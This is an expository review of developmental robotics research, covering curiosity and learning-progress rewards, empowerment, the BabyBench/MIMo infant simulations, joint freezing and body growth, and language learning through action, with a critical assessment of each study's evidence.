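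Some places are out of the robot's reach, and others are too hard to reach for now. Baranes and Oudeyer's system, SAGG-RIAC, therefore chooses goals by competence progress, the rate at which the robot is getting better at reaching goals of a certain kind. If its hand used to miss the goals in one area by 12 centimetres and now misses by 4, its progress there is 8 centimetres. If it always misses the goals in another area by 30 centimetres because the arm is too short, its progress there is zero, and it soon stops choosing those goals without needing to be told the length of its arm.

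Once the robot has picked a goal, a lower level of the system starts from the movement that came closest to similar goals in the past, tries variations and stores the results. These local records also solve the problem of averaging, because the robot improves on one solution that works, such as the arm with its elbow to the left, instead of blending it with another.

Baranes and Oudeyer tested the system in three set-ups: an arm with many more joints than it needed, a four-legged robot that learned to walk in any direction, and an arm that learned to control a fishing rod with a flexible line. They report that exploring goals could be much faster than exploring motor commands. Choosing goals by competence progress worked significantly better than choosing them at random, and better than several standard methods of choosing motor commands. The robots moved on to harder goals as they improved,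 and they discovered which goals they could not reach.

The comparison between progress-based and random goals is more revealing, since even a robot with no curiosity benefits from setting goals because of the geometry. The extra benefit of measuring progress depends on how many possible goals are worthless. If all goals are reachable and about equally difficult, random goals should do nearly as well.

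Baranes and Oudeyer also helped the robots learn. Most importantly, they decided what counted as a goal. They also gave the robots motor synergies, which are built-in patterns that move several joints together and so reduce the number of settings to learn. Before a robot attempted a goal, they returned it to the same rest position, much as infants sometimes return to a rest position before they reach.

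### Learning to make sounds

The same principle can be applied to how infants learn to vocalise. *Self-Organization of Early Vocal Development in Infants and Machines*, by Moulin-Frier, Nguyen and Oudeyer (2014), describes a simulated learner with models of the human vocal tract and hearing. The learner chose sounds as goals and favoured those on which it was making progress. It first learned to produce vocal sounds, then varied simple sounds without articulating them, and finally focused on babbling syllable-like sounds. Infants go through a broadly similar sequence.

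The simulated learner could also hear sounds made by others. At first it had little to gain from imitating them, because it could not yet make such complex sounds. As its control improved, imitation began to offer more progress than its own experiments, and it switched to imitating. This is an attractive explanation of why surrounding speech might influence a child's babbling more with age, since it does not require a separate mechanism that turns imitation on at a certain age.

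In an earlier robot experiment, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) examined whether children might discover communication by playing with their surroundings. In *Discovering communication*, they placed a robot motivated by learning progress among objects that communicated and objects that did not. Neither model shows that infants measure their own progress. A vocal tract makes some sounds easier to produce than others, so learners with a different form of curiosity, or learners that practised everything, might master the sounds in the same order.

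### Empowerment

Rewards for progress fade as the agent learns. Some intrinsic rewards do not, and Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, organised the many computational approaches into a typology. One reward that behaves very differently from learning progress is empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its later sensations. In symbols,

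E = max I(A; S′) = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)],

where A is the action, S′ is what the agent senses afterwards and H is the entropy introduced earlier. The maximum is over all the ways of distributing choices among the available actions. The motor and sensor described earlier, where the sensor copied the command correctly 90% of the time, have an empowerment of about 0.53 bits.

A robot on a tiled floor can stay where it is or move one tile in any of four directions. In the middle of the room, its five actions lead to five different tiles, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner, two of the moves push it against a wall and leave it where it is, so only three outcomes remain and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A robot rewarded for empowerment would leave the corner. It would also ignore the random light, because nothing it does changes the flicker.

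Empowerment measures how much an agent can control, so unlike learning progress, it does not decline when the robot masters a room. The robot in the middle of the floor receives 2.3 bits of reward at every step, however well it knows the room, and is rewarded for finding something new only if that widens its options. Empowerment also treats all distinguishable outcomes alike, so being able to break a vase in five different ways counts as much as being able to reach five tiles.

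### The BabyBench competition

In 2025, the BabyBench competition at ICDL, the field's conference on development and learning, let researchers compare their ideas about curiosity on the same simulated infant, MIMo. According to BabyBench's *About* page, entrants had to get MIMo to touch its own body and look at its own hands without programming the movements. Infants do both within the first few months of life, and hand regard (prolonged looking at the hands) typically appears at two to three months. The competition's version of MIMo had the proportions of an 18-month-old, so its body was that of a much older child than the infants who first show these behaviours.

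The simulator supplied no reward. According to BabyBench's *Prepare a submission*, entrants wrote their own training procedure and could use any learning method, even handcrafted mechanisms. Judges gave each entry up to ten points, partly for how plausible the learning was. Entrants generally could not alter the surroundings, which were designed to help specific behaviours emerge, according to BabyBench's *FAQ*.

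Lucas Yang, Daniela Corbetta and Lorenzo Jamone won. The other two nominees were Magdalena Yordanova and Xiaoyi Wu. ICDL's *Awards and Challenges* lists the names without scores or methods, so we can't tell from the result which kind of curiosity worked best.

Baby Sophia, the simulated infant that Zarifis and colleagues trained in BabyBench's simulator, is more informative. They grouped its 17,175 touch sensors into 34 body parts on each side and gave it points for touching them:

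- 5 points for touching a part for the first time ever, and 1 for the first time in an episode
- 10 points the first time a particular hand touched a particular part
- bonuses of 5 points for reaching 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 different parts in an episode
- 10 points at the end if the two hands had touched similar numbers of parts

Repeated touches of the same part also earned points at first, but fewer each time. The reward fell to zero after ten touches and then became a penalty. Zarifis and colleagues call this an anti-boredom mechanism. The trained infant touched 32 of the 34 parts when training started from the same posture at first and from random postures later. It touched only 26 when training always started from the same posture, and 24 when it always started from random ones.

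Hand regard was less successful. Baby Sophia first learned what its hands looked like through motor babbling, then received a reward for every hand that each eye could see. It would have earned 2 points per step with both hands visible to both eyes, compared with 0.5 for one hand. It learned to keep its left hand in front of its face, visible to each eye at least 98% of the time. The right hand was almost never in view, so the average over both hands and both eyes was 50.6%. Finding the better solution required bringing the second hand into view while keeping the first there, and the random variation in the agent's movements was too small for that.

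Baby Sophia is weak evidence that curiosity alone can drive this kind of learning. The reward for each visible hand and the bonus for using both hands equally are rewards for the assigned task, even if the agent computes the first from its own camera images. Only the points for new touches reward anything like novelty. The researchers compared different training schedules but did not remove the rewards one at a time, so we can't tell whether novelty alone would have been enough. They also describe the agent's progress as similar to an infant's. Infants discover their bodies from the head towards the feet, but the researchers report how much of its body the agent touched in the end, not the order in which it discovered the parts.

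### How much of the order do designers decide?

In the Playground experiment, the robot took up activities in order of how many settings they required. Looking requires two settings, biting three and bashing four. Oudeyer and colleagues present this order as a sign that the robot moved from simple to complex behaviour on its own. But they had chosen the settings, which largely determined how difficult each activity was. Rewarding learning progress then led the robot to the easier activities first. If they had given biting separate controls for speed, angle and pressure, and bashing only a single control, the robot might well have learned to bash first.

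The sensors matter just as much, because a robot can make progress only in predicting what it senses. Without the sensor in its mouth, the AIBO would have had nothing to learn from biting, except perhaps how crouching changes its view. The researchers also reduced everything the robot perceived to three yes-or-no values, two of which concerned biting and bashing, so it is not surprising that the robot ended up doing both.

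Even the choice of units can change which activity the robot prefers. If its error in predicting the position of its hand falls from 10 centimetres to 5, its squared error in metres falls by 0.01 − 0.0025 = 0.0075. If its error in predicting a yes-or-no sensor falls by 0.10 over the same period, it prefers that activity. Had the designer measured in centimetres, the squared error for the hand would have fallen by 75, and the robot would have ignored the other sensor. Designers avoid absurd results by putting the sensors on a common scale, but there is no neutral way to decide how many centimetres equal a given amount of biting. Oudeyer and colleagues recognise a version of this problem when they ask how a robot could compare progress between activities that use different kinds of representation.

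Goal exploration gives the designer still more influence. A robot whose goals are positions of its hand will never set out to make a noise, though it may make one by accident. SAGG-RIAC selects which goals to practise and when, but only within a space of goals that a person has defined. According to Oudeyer and colleagues, one of the most challenging questions for developmental approaches is whether goals could emerge from simpler processes, without anyone providing them explicitly.

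Still, the designers did not program the schedule. They did not know in advance when the AIBO would move on from looking around, and identical robots went through different sequences. Oudeyer and colleagues use the term "progress niche" for a situation in which a particular agent can learn quickly at a particular time. The designers controlled only two of the things a niche depends on, the body and the surroundings. A niche also depends on what the agent has already learned, and it disappears once the agent has exploited it.

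Infants don't start from a neutral design either. Evolution has given them a mouth and hands full of touch receptors, reflexes and a visual system that favours certain patterns, and BabyBench advises entrants to consider that genes may have fixed the course of self-touch in advance. Researchers can therefore legitimately build such features into a robot, but it is a problem if they then count the order in which behaviours appear as evidence for curiosity. Oudeyer and colleagues suggest that a drive for progress could explain why infants attend first to their own bodies, then to people and then to objects, although they stress that their system is not a model of human development and that other drives must be involved. A learner with a different motive could follow much the same sequence because its body is easier to predict than people are, and because people adapt their behaviour to the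 child.

Researchers could separate these influences by experiment. If they changed the reward but kept the same robot, any change in the order would be due to the kind of curiosity. They could also keep the reward and change the sensors, or the number of settings per action, to learn how much the robot's design contributes. The AIBO simulation ran 200 times unattended, so neither experiment would have needed much more than computer time.

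## How growth and limited abilities affect learning

An infant's body changes the whole time she is learning, whereas the AIBO on the play mat kept the same body and sensors throughout. She starts with blurred sight, weak muscles and little control over her joints. In 1982, Turkewitz and Kenny proposed that these limits are useful because they simplify the first problems an infant has to solve. As Lungarella and colleagues explain it, a newborn who sees little detail, contrast or colour isn't overloaded with information she couldn't use.

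Limits also hold development back, since an infant can't acquire an ability until she has everything it requires. To show that a limit helps, researchers need to find that a learner who once had the limit becomes more capable, or reaches the same level sooner, than one who never had it.

### Freezing and freeing joints

The physiologist Nikolai Bernstein asked how people learn to control a body with so many joints and muscles, when many combinations produce the same movement. He proposed that learners go through three stages. In the first, which he called freezing, they hold the joints farthest from the trunk, such as the wrist and ankle, nearly still. Then they gradually free these joints and try more complex movements. Finally, they learn to use gravity and the momentum of their limbs.

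Suppose a movement uses three joints with ten possible settings each, which makes 1,000 combinations. A learner who finds the best setting for one joint, then frees the second and then the third, needs only 30 trials. But if the best setting for the first joint changes once the others start to move, the learner may end up with a poor combination.

In their first few months, infants move their hips, knees and ankles closely together when they kick. However, Lungarella and colleagues cite later studies in which the number of joints in use rose or fell with practice, depending on the task. Borjon, Abney and colleagues (2018), in *Developmentally Changing Attractor Dynamics of Manual Actions with Objects in Late Infancy*, point out that few studies have directly tested the idea of gradual freeing of the joints in infants. They recorded 43 infants aged 9 to 24 months playing with toys. The typical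 movements of the preferred hand became about 9% more varied by their measure, while those of the other hand did not change significantly. This fits the idea, but the sensors were on the wrists, so the study couldn't measure how many joints the infants were using.

Young infants make stepping movements that disappear at four or five months and return when they learn to walk, at about a year. According to Veskos and Demiris, in *Developmental acquisition of entrainment skills in robot swinging*, later research found that the movements disappear because infants' legs gain weight faster than their muscles gain strength. This is a simpler explanation than freezing, which the gap had also been taken as an example of.

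In *On the interplay between morphological, neural and environmental dynamics*, Lungarella and Berthouze (2002) tested freezing joints on a small humanoid robot that learned to swing. They found that the robot explored more efficiently if it started with fewer joints free to move. In *Adaptivity through Physical Immaturity* (2002), they suggested that the first movements the robot finds need not be the best ones, because they mainly guide the coordination of the joints freed later.

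*Adaptivity through alternate freeing and freezing of degrees of freedom* (2002) reports that freeing the joints one after another was no longer enough when the robot was disturbed while learning. The robot had to freeze and free them alternately. In *Motor skill acquisition under environmental perturbations*, Berthouze and Lungarella suggest that disturbances that destabilise the learner or make the task more complex may trigger renewed freezing.

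Veskos and Demiris repeated the swinging task with a different kind of oscillator driving the joints, and found that freezing made things worse.

| Joints in use | Largest swing (camera units) |
|---|---|
| Knees only | 61 |
| Hips only | 163 |
| Hips first, knees released later | 190 |
| Both from the start, with separate oscillators | 201 |
| Both from the start, with linked oscillators | 206 |

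The staged robot also took far longer to reach a steady swing. This is compatible with the earlier result because the robot wasn't learning, so there was no search for freezing to shorten. The researchers had set the oscillators by hand, and once the robot was swinging, the knees fell into rhythm within a single cycle. Freezing may also have a drawback, since the staged robot settled into a slightly smaller swing even after it could use all the same joints.

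In *Simulating development in a real robot*, Gómez, Lungarella and colleagues limited a robot's senses and neural network as well as its joints. The robot, an industrial arm, had to move a coloured object from the edge of a camera's view to the centre. It started with blurred images, few pressure sensors, one working joint and a small neural network. Each time it mastered the task, the researchers sharpened the images, freed a joint, and added sensors and neurons, until it matched a second system that had been complete from the start.

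The staged robot mastered the task with its full equipment after about 4,150 learning cycles, including all its earlier practice. The system that was complete from the start needed about 7,480. At 0.35 seconds per cycle, those totals are roughly 24 and 44 minutes. Only about 2,480 of the staged robot's cycles came after the last upgrade, so what it had learned with one and two joints carried over to three. However, the researchers changed everything at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the blur helped. The small network alone might have produced most of the gain.

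### Robots whose bodies grow

Freezing a joint is easier than making a robot grow, so most research on growth uses simulations. In *Morphological Change in Machines Accelerates the Evolution of Robust Behavior*, Bongard (2011) used artificial evolution to find controllers that would take a legged robot to a light. Some robots had upright legs throughout. Others started out crawling on their bellies and gradually rose onto their legs, and over the generations this early phase shortened until the robots stood upright from the start. Successful controllers evolved sooner in the robots with changing bodies, and these controllers worked better when random forces disturbed the robots. A robot on its belly can't fall over, so the controllers could evolve to steer before they had to balance.

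*How Morphological Development Can Guide Evolution* (Kriegman, Cheney and Bongard, 2018) compared simulated soft robots whose shape and control changed steadily during their lives with robots whose shape and control stayed fixed. The robots that could change evolved to be faster. Evolution also settled on bodies for them that worked with many controllers, then continued to improve the controllers. In both studies, the improvement came from selection over generations, and no individual robot learned from its own experience, so the studies are only indirect evidence about childhood.

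Naya-Varela, Faina and Duro (2020), in *Some Experiments on the influence of Problem Hardness in Morphological Development*, tested whether growth helps more when a task is harder. They used artificial evolution to train networks to control walking in robots with four, six or eight legs. In the comparison runs, the legs were always 17.5 centimetres long. In the other runs, the legs started at 10 centimetres and reached full length after 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 or 120 of the 300 generations. Each condition had 30 runs.

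The four-legged robots walked significantly farther if their legs finished growing at generation 60 (p = 0.002) or 80 (p = 0.02). The six-legged robots benefited only from the fastest growth (p = 0.012), and the eight-legged robots didn't benefit from growth at any speed. Naya-Varela and colleagues conclude that growth is more useful for harder problems. They reason that walking is harder for a robot with fewer legs because it has fewer stable ways to walk.

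That conclusion is less certain than it looks. The researchers made 18 comparisons, so about one p-value would fall below 0.05 by chance even if growth had no effect. A standard correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.0028, and only the best of the four-legged results meets that threshold. The number of legs also affects more than difficulty. The four-legged robots walked farthest because their bodies could twist more, so they may simply have had more room for improvement. In *An Experiment in Morphological Development for Learning ANN Based Controllers* (2020), the same researchers describe earlier results on growing robots as inconsistent, with growth sometimes producing worse results than a fixed body.

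### Growth or just change?

A growing robot starts small and its body keeps changing, and either could explain any learning advantage it has. *Morphological Wobbling Can Help Robots Learn* (Benureau and Tani, 2022) studied bodily change without growth. The robot was a simulated starfish with six soft tentacles, and 24 numbers determined how it moved. In each round it tried 20 ways of moving, kept the best five and varied them to produce 15 new ones. For roughly the first half of the 4,000 rounds, the researchers made the robot's mass rise and fall around its adult value. They kept its body fixed for the rest.

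When the robot's mass varied by 50% in each direction, with a full cycle every 25 rounds, it ended up moving about twice as far as a robot whose body had never changed. Varying its size or muscle stiffness had much the same effect. Benureau and Tani had expected slow, moderate changes to work best. They also found that pausing the changes gave no advantage.

This robot never had an early stage in which its problems were simpler, so its advantage must have come from the changes to its body. A robot with a fixed body quickly found a mediocre way of moving and kept it, because most small variations were worse. When the body changed, that movement was no longer the best available, and the search moved on to others. Over the first 2,000 rounds, the search travelled almost nine times as far through the space of possible movements with wobbling as without.

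Benureau and Tani acknowledge that a less crude learning method might not get stuck. They also tested only one two-dimensional robot, which had no sensors and moved on flat ground. Even so, their result raises doubts about any study that compares a growing robot only with a fixed one. Bongard's robots, for example, may have become robust because their controllers had to work in many different bodies, whether or not the easy body came first.

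### Rolling over in an infant's body

MIMo, the simulated infant, allows researchers to study growth with realistic proportions. López and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

size = a log(x + b) + c

to measurements of each part of the body, where x is age in months. MIMo's height and head circumference stay within one standard deviation of the World Health Organization's averages for infants. Because measurements of infants' strength are rare, the researchers made the strength of each joint proportional to the volume of the body part that moves it. MIMo could lift its head and legs at a younger age than infants do, but this was an easier test, as the researchers simply ran its motors at full power.

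Philipp, López and Triesch (2026), in *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model*, trained MIMo to roll from its back onto its front in bodies aged one, three, six and nine months. The learning method and the amount of practice, just under three hours, were the same for all four. MIMo received 500 points for completing a roll, and at every other step it received

r = 100(ρₜ₊₁ − ρₜ) − 0.02 Σc².

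Here ρ measures which way the trunk faces, from −1 (lying on the back) to 1 (lying on the front), and c stands for the motor commands, so effort lowers the score.

MIMo succeeded more often and rolled faster in the older bodies. To separate the effects of size and strength, the researchers tested the trained infants in mixed bodies, such as one with the size of a nine-month-old and the strength of a three-month-old. MIMo rarely managed to roll at any size when it had the strength of a one-month-old, and size made little difference when it had the strength of a six- or nine-month-old.

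Some of MIMo's behaviour resembled that of real infants. It rolled in a variety of ways, keeping different limbs still and moving the others in different orders. The researchers compared how often each kind of roll occurred in MIMo and in infants, on a scale from 0 (identical frequencies) to 1 (no overlap), and every comparison scored below 0.3. Nobody had rewarded variety or shown MIMo how infants roll, so the variety was emergent, although the rolling itself was not.

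Unlike infants, each trained MIMo always rolled to the same side. Some could roll over in a one-month-old's body, which real infants can't do at that age. MIMo also rolled about six times as fast as infants, so the researchers had to classify its movements using a time window a third as long and a speed threshold three times as high. The close match depends partly on those choices.

MIMo's body stayed the same age throughout each training run, so the study shows how a weak body holds learning back but does not test whether starting weak helps an infant later. To test that, researchers would have to train one MIMo while its body grew from one month to nine months, and compare it with another trained only in the nine-month-old body. Philipp and colleagues plan to add growth during training.

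### Blurred images and short memories

MIMo's eyesight also improves with age. Finer stripes have a higher spatial frequency f, measured in cycles per degree of the visual field. If MIMo's acuity is a, stripes keep a fraction 1 − f/a of their contrast in its image and disappear once f reaches a. With an acuity of 4 cycles per degree, stripes at 1 cycle per degree keep 75% of their contrast and stripes at 3 keep 25%.

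Vogelsang and colleagues (2018), in *Potential Downside of High Initial Visual Acuity*, used artificial networks to study how this blur might help a learner. They were prompted by children born with cataracts who gain their sight only after an operation, and who therefore skip the blurriest period and later have difficulty recognising faces. Networks trained on blurred faces and then on sharp ones recognised faces over a wider range of blur than networks trained only on sharp ones. The networks that started with blurred faces had learned to combine information from larger areas of the image.

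The benefit seems to depend on what the network is learning to recognise. In 2021, Jang and Tong trained networks on images that went gradually from blurred to clear. Networks trained on faces could still recognise blurred faces at the end of training, but networks trained on objects lost most of their ability to recognise blurred objects, because they came to rely on fine detail. Jang and Tong concluded that blurred sight in infancy can't fully explain how adults recognise blurred objects.

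A similar dispute concerns language. In *Learning and Development in Neural Networks*, Elman (1993) trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. In a sentence such as "the dogs that the boy feeds bark", the network has to remember that "dogs" is plural to predict "bark" rather than "barks". The network failed when it trained on the full language from the start. It succeeded when Elman began with simple sentences, and also when he gave it the full language but repeatedly erased its memory after a few words, then gradually let it remember more. The second method is closer to immaturity because it limits the learner's memory rather than the training sentences. A short memory keeps the network from processing long sentences as a whole until it has learned the short patterns inside them.

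Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence*, ran similar simulations, and their networks learned the full language without starting small. When they made the language more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs, starting small made learning worse. Meaning gives a network extra clues about which distant words belong together, and a network that sees only simple sentences at first can't use them. Rohde and Plaut suspected that Elman's network had failed on the full language because its initial connections were too weak. If so, starting small had made up for a poor choice of settings.

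Later attempts to teach networks in stages have given the idea little support. In the 2023 BabyLM challenge, entrants trained language models on roughly as many words as a child hears. Many ordered the text from easy to hard, but the organisers reported that this was largely unsuccessful, with modest gains in some cases.

### Telling a useful limit from a delay

A limit is most likely to help if the learner would otherwise settle on a poor solution, or if what it learns under the limit still applies afterwards. The robot arm met the second condition, because its skill with each joint remained useful when it gained another. A limit is likely to do harm if it hides information that the full problem requires, such as the meanings in Rohde and Plaut's language. If an unrestricted learner can already solve the problem easily, a limit mostly uses up practice time.

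To tell these cases apart, researchers should train both learners until neither is improving, and include the early practice in the total training time. If the two end up equally good, the limit affected only the speed of learning, and the total shows whether it saved or wasted time. Gómez and colleagues counted the early practice but compared only how long each system took to master the task, so they showed that the staged robot learned faster, but not that it ended up performing better.

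If the restricted learner does finish ahead, researchers can present the same stages in reverse or in random order. Legs that shrink, or images that go from sharp to blurred, provide as much variety as the usual order. If these altered orders help as much, the benefit didn't come from starting small.

A third comparison changes the learner, for example by giving the unrestricted one stronger initial connections or more random exploration. If this removes the advantage of early limits, as it apparently did for Elman's network, an engineer can improve the learner instead of limiting it at first. The limits might still matter for infants, whose learning nobody can redesign. Benureau and Tani suggest that animals may resemble their starfish in this respect. An animal that quickly finds a passable way of moving is more likely to survive, and growth may later push it to find a better one.

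## Learning about objects and words through action

A movement that has worked several times can become a habit that an infant repeats even when it no longer works. In a classic test, an experimenter repeatedly hides a toy under one of two lids, at place A, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides the toy under the other lid, at B, while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, infants of about eight to ten months often reach for A again.

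Piaget took this A-not-B error as a sign that infants do not yet understand that objects exist independently of their own actions. But Smith, Thelen and colleagues (1999) found in *Knowing in the Context of Acting* that infants make the same error when the experimenter hides nothing and only draws their attention to one of the lids, so a false belief about hidden toys can't explain the error in that case.

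### The dynamic field model

Thelen, Schöner and colleagues (2001), in *The Dynamics of Embodiment*, explained the error as a competition between the fading effect of seeing something happen at B and a memory of reaching to A. Their model is a field, a row of simulated neurons that each stand for one direction of reach. Write u(x, t) for the activation of direction x at time t. In a common form of the equation,

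τ ∂u(x, t)/∂t = −u(x, t) + S(x, t) + h + ∫ w(x − x′) f(u(x′, t)) dx′.

The constant τ sets how slowly activation changes, S is the input and h is the resting level. The integral adds the influence of every other direction x′. The function f represents a threshold, and once activation passes it, neighbouring directions excite each other and inhibit distant ones. The simulated infant reaches in the direction with the highest activation.

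The input comes from the lids, which favour neither side, from the experimenter's brief action at B, and from memory. Each reach leaves a memory trace for its direction, so after several reaches to A, the field receives extra input for that direction before the next trial starts.

A simple example, which leaves out h and the integral, shows how this produces the error. Suppose the lids contribute 2 units at each place, the memory adds 1 at A, and the hiding brings the activation at B to 5. When the experimenter finishes, B leads A by 5 to 3. The activation at B then falls towards 2 and after t seconds is

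2 + 3e^(−t/τ),

while A stays at 3. The two are equal when t = τ ln 3, or about 2.2 seconds if τ is 2 seconds. An infant who may reach after one second will choose B, and one who has to wait three seconds will choose A. If more reaches to A had raised the memory to 2 units, A would overtake B after only 0.8 seconds.

Diamond found in 1985 that the delay needed to produce the error grew from under 2 seconds at seven and a half months to over 10 seconds at a year. Thelen and colleagues reproduced this kind of change by raising h, the resting level. When h is higher, seeing the object hidden at B pushes activation there past the threshold, and the activation then sustains itself and suppresses A. This shows that a small, general change could be enough to remove the error, but not what changes in a real infant's brain, because the researchers chose h to fit the behaviour.

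An experiment on posture supports the model. Smith and colleagues had infants sit while they reached for A, then stood them up before the trials at B. The infants made far fewer errors. The lids had not moved, but reaching for them while standing feels different and requires different movements, so the memory of the earlier reaches no longer matched. If infants remembered only that the toy belongs at A, standing up should have made no difference.

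The habit of reaching is probably not the whole explanation, though. *Infants' Perseverative Search Errors Are Induced by Pragmatic Misinterpretation* (Topál, Gergely and colleagues, 2008) reported that ten-month-olds made fewer errors when the experimenter did not look at or talk to them while hiding the toy. The researchers suggest that infants think a friendly adult is teaching them where the toy belongs. Supporters of the field model replied that an adult's signals also change where infants attend, which the model can represent as a change in input. That reply may be right, but it also shows how easily the model can accommodate an unexpected result.

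### Posture and the names of things

Posture also affects which object an infant thinks a new word refers to. *Posture Affects How Robots and Infants Map Words to Objects* (Morse, Benitez and colleagues, 2015) reports five experiments with an iCub, followed by four with infants that tested predictions from the robot experiments.

In the basic procedure, the experimenter showed the robot one object on its left and another on its right several times, so that it turned to a different side for each. The experimenter then removed both objects, drew the robot's attention to the empty place on the left and said a new name. With the objects in new positions, the robot heard the name again and had to find the object it referred to. Over 20 repetitions, it consistently chose the object it had seen on the left, although nobody had said the name while that object was in view. The robot failed when each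 object had appeared on both sides.

The robot's controller consisted of self-organising maps, like those Hoffmann's group used for artificial skin. One map represented what the robot saw and another its posture. Hebbian connections linked what the robot saw and the words it heard to its posture at the time. Looking left therefore became associated first with the object and then with its name. When the robot later heard the name, the word activated the posture, which activated the object's features, so the robot could recognise the object even in a new place.

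Infants chose in much the same way as the robot. In some experiments, the experimenter named an object that was in plain view but in the place where the infant had previously seen the other object. Place still strongly influenced what the infants learned, even though what they could see at that moment was the better guide. Changing posture between sitting and standing weakened this influence in both the infants and the robot.

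On this account, a learner can use its own posture to connect the sights and sounds that belong together. Posture is always available and needs no names or coordinates. A disembodied program could do the same with a number for "left" or "right", so the original effect doesn't require a body. The effect of standing up is better evidence, because standing changes the learner's posture but not the object's place in the room. However, people often remember things less well when their surroundings change, so the bodily explanation would be stronger if changing the lighting or the tablecloth had less effect than standing up.

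### Combining words the robot has learned

Morse's robot learned names one at a time. People can also understand new combinations of words they know, an ability researchers call compositional generalisation. A child who knows "push", "red" and "cup" can usually push a red cup on request, even if they have never heard the three words together.

Jun Tani's group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology studies how robots learn about objects and words through action, using recurrent networks, which carry information from one moment to the next. The network predicts what the robot will see and feel, then uses the prediction error to correct its estimate of the hidden state of the world and, over many trials, to improve its connections. It also receives sentences and has to link them to the same internal state that produces the predictions and movements. "Push red" and "push blue" involve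 similar movements, while "push red" and "grasp red" involve objects that look alike. A network that represents the verb and the colour separately can reuse each of them in other phrases.

Five objects and eight verbs make 40 combinations from only 13 words, so a robot that can recombine words can need much less training. Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Compositionality through Interactive Learning of Language and Action of Robots*, taught a simulated robot arm some of the combinations and tested it on the rest. Tinker and colleagues, from the same group, report that when training covered 80% of the combinations, success on the untrained ones rose from 57% with three objects and three verbs to 71% with five objects and eight verbs. When the researchers removed the network's visual attention or its working memory, the arm could no longer carry out its goals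 accurately. People had supplied the correct movements during training, so the arm learned to connect language with actions but didn't discover the actions itself.

### A robot that teaches itself to follow commands

Tinker and colleagues removed the demonstrations. Their simulated robot resembles a small truck with a crane, and has two wheels, an arm with two joints, 16 touch sensors and a 16 × 16 pixel camera that also measures distance. In each trial, it shares an otherwise empty arena with two objects and has up to 30 steps to carry out a command such as "push left red cone".

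Six verbs, six colours and five shapes combine to make 180 commands. The robot practised 60 of them, and the researchers tested it on the other 120. It received a reward for carrying out the command it was given. It also heard a second voice, which named any goal it achieved, even if nobody had asked for it. A robot that accidentally pushed a blue pole while looking for a red cone would therefore learn the words for what it had done.

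At each step, the full reward was

r + η D_KL(q‖p) + αH(π).

Here r is the reward for obeying the command, and H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is higher when the robot's movements vary more. The middle term, the robot's curiosity, measures how far a new sensation moves the network's estimate of the hidden state, from p before the sensation to q after it. For example, if both estimates are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, a sensation that moves the mean by 1 gives a reward of 0.5 and one that moves it by 2 gives a reward of 2, before multiplying by η. Unlike a reward for plain surprise, this one need not keep the robot in front of a flickering light, because a network that has learned to ignore the flicker will barely change its estimate.

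Training the network lowers this reward by reducing the gap between p and q, while the policy favours actions that widen it. As the robot learns what happens when it bumps into a cone, bumping into cones becomes less rewarding. Midway through training, the robots often seemed to play, acting on the objects without completing the command.

After 60,000 trials, robots with every form of curiosity carried out 85.1% of the unfamiliar commands, compared with 41% for robots without curiosity. The latter reached 80.8% after 120,000 trials. They received a reward only for obeying and for varying their movements, so curiosity was evidently not necessary for combining words.

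General curiosity also may not have produced the whole gain. The most successful robots were curious about the voice that named their achievements, as well as about what they saw and felt. That voice spoke only when a robot achieved a goal the researchers had defined, so rewarding robots for informative words also rewarded them for achieving those goals. Robots that were curious only about what they saw and felt did better than robots with no curiosity, but not as well as those that were also curious about the voice.

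Learning to predict may have mattered more than either. Tinker and colleagues also trained a more conventional network that had memory but no curiosity and did not learn to predict its sensations. When it had to learn all six verbs, it carried out almost none of the commands. With three of the easier verbs, it carried out about 59% of unfamiliar commands. The two designs also differ in size and in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of prediction.

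Vocabulary size made an even bigger difference than curiosity. With only four verbs, four colours and three shapes, success on unfamiliar commands fell from 85.1% to 29%, although the robots still learned the commands they had practised. Tinker and colleagues conclude that a richer set of combinations encourages generalisation. But they always trained on a third of the commands, so the small vocabulary provided 16 practice commands instead of 60, and each verb appeared in an average of four instead of ten. The robots with the larger vocabulary may have generalised better because they practised each word in more combinations. A fair test would add words while keeping the number of practised combinations per word the same.

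### Exceptions and the U-shaped curve

Children learning English often say "went" correctly, then start saying "goed", and later return to "went". Psychologists explain this U-shaped pattern by saying that children first memorise the word, then overuse the "-ed" rule, and finally learn which words are exceptions.

Tinker and colleagues looked for the same pattern by swapping the meanings of two commands. The robot now succeeded at "watch magenta pillar" only by going near the green pole, and at "be near green pole" only by watching the magenta pillar. The other commands kept their usual meanings. In nine of ten robots, success on the swapped commands rose, fell and rose again to a higher level than before. In all ten robots trained without the swap, success on the same two commands rose steadily.

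In one robot, the network's representations of the commands had no clear order after 15,000 trials. After 30,000, the network had wrongly grouped "watch magenta pillar" with the other "watch" commands. By 60,000, it had moved the command to the "be near" group. The drop in performance therefore happened while the network was learning the general rule, which fits the usual explanation of children's errors.

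On average, the robots finished with 83% success on practised commands, 74% on unfamiliar ones and 51% on the exceptions, where individual robots ranged from 5% to 90%. The ten robots had the same body and learning algorithm and differed only in their random starting conditions and subsequent experience. Some early difference must determine whether a robot recovers from overusing the rule, but the study doesn't identify it.

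The U-shaped curve is emergent, since no one programmed the robots to get worse before they got better. But it is not evidence that a learner needs a body, because Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 network produced a similar curve while learning English past tenses from the sounds of verbs alone.

### Does the learner need to act?

To find out what action contributes, researchers could record everything one crane robot senses and does, then train an identical network on the recording without letting it choose any actions. If the second network learned to predict and to connect words with events as well as the first, acting would have mattered mainly as a way of collecting useful data. Held and Hein used a similar design with kittens in 1963. One kitten walked inside a patterned drum, and its movements carried another kitten in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the active kitten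 developed normal visual control of its paws.

Models trained on recordings from infants come close to this experiment. The infant chose where to look and what to pick up, and the model receives only the resulting recordings.

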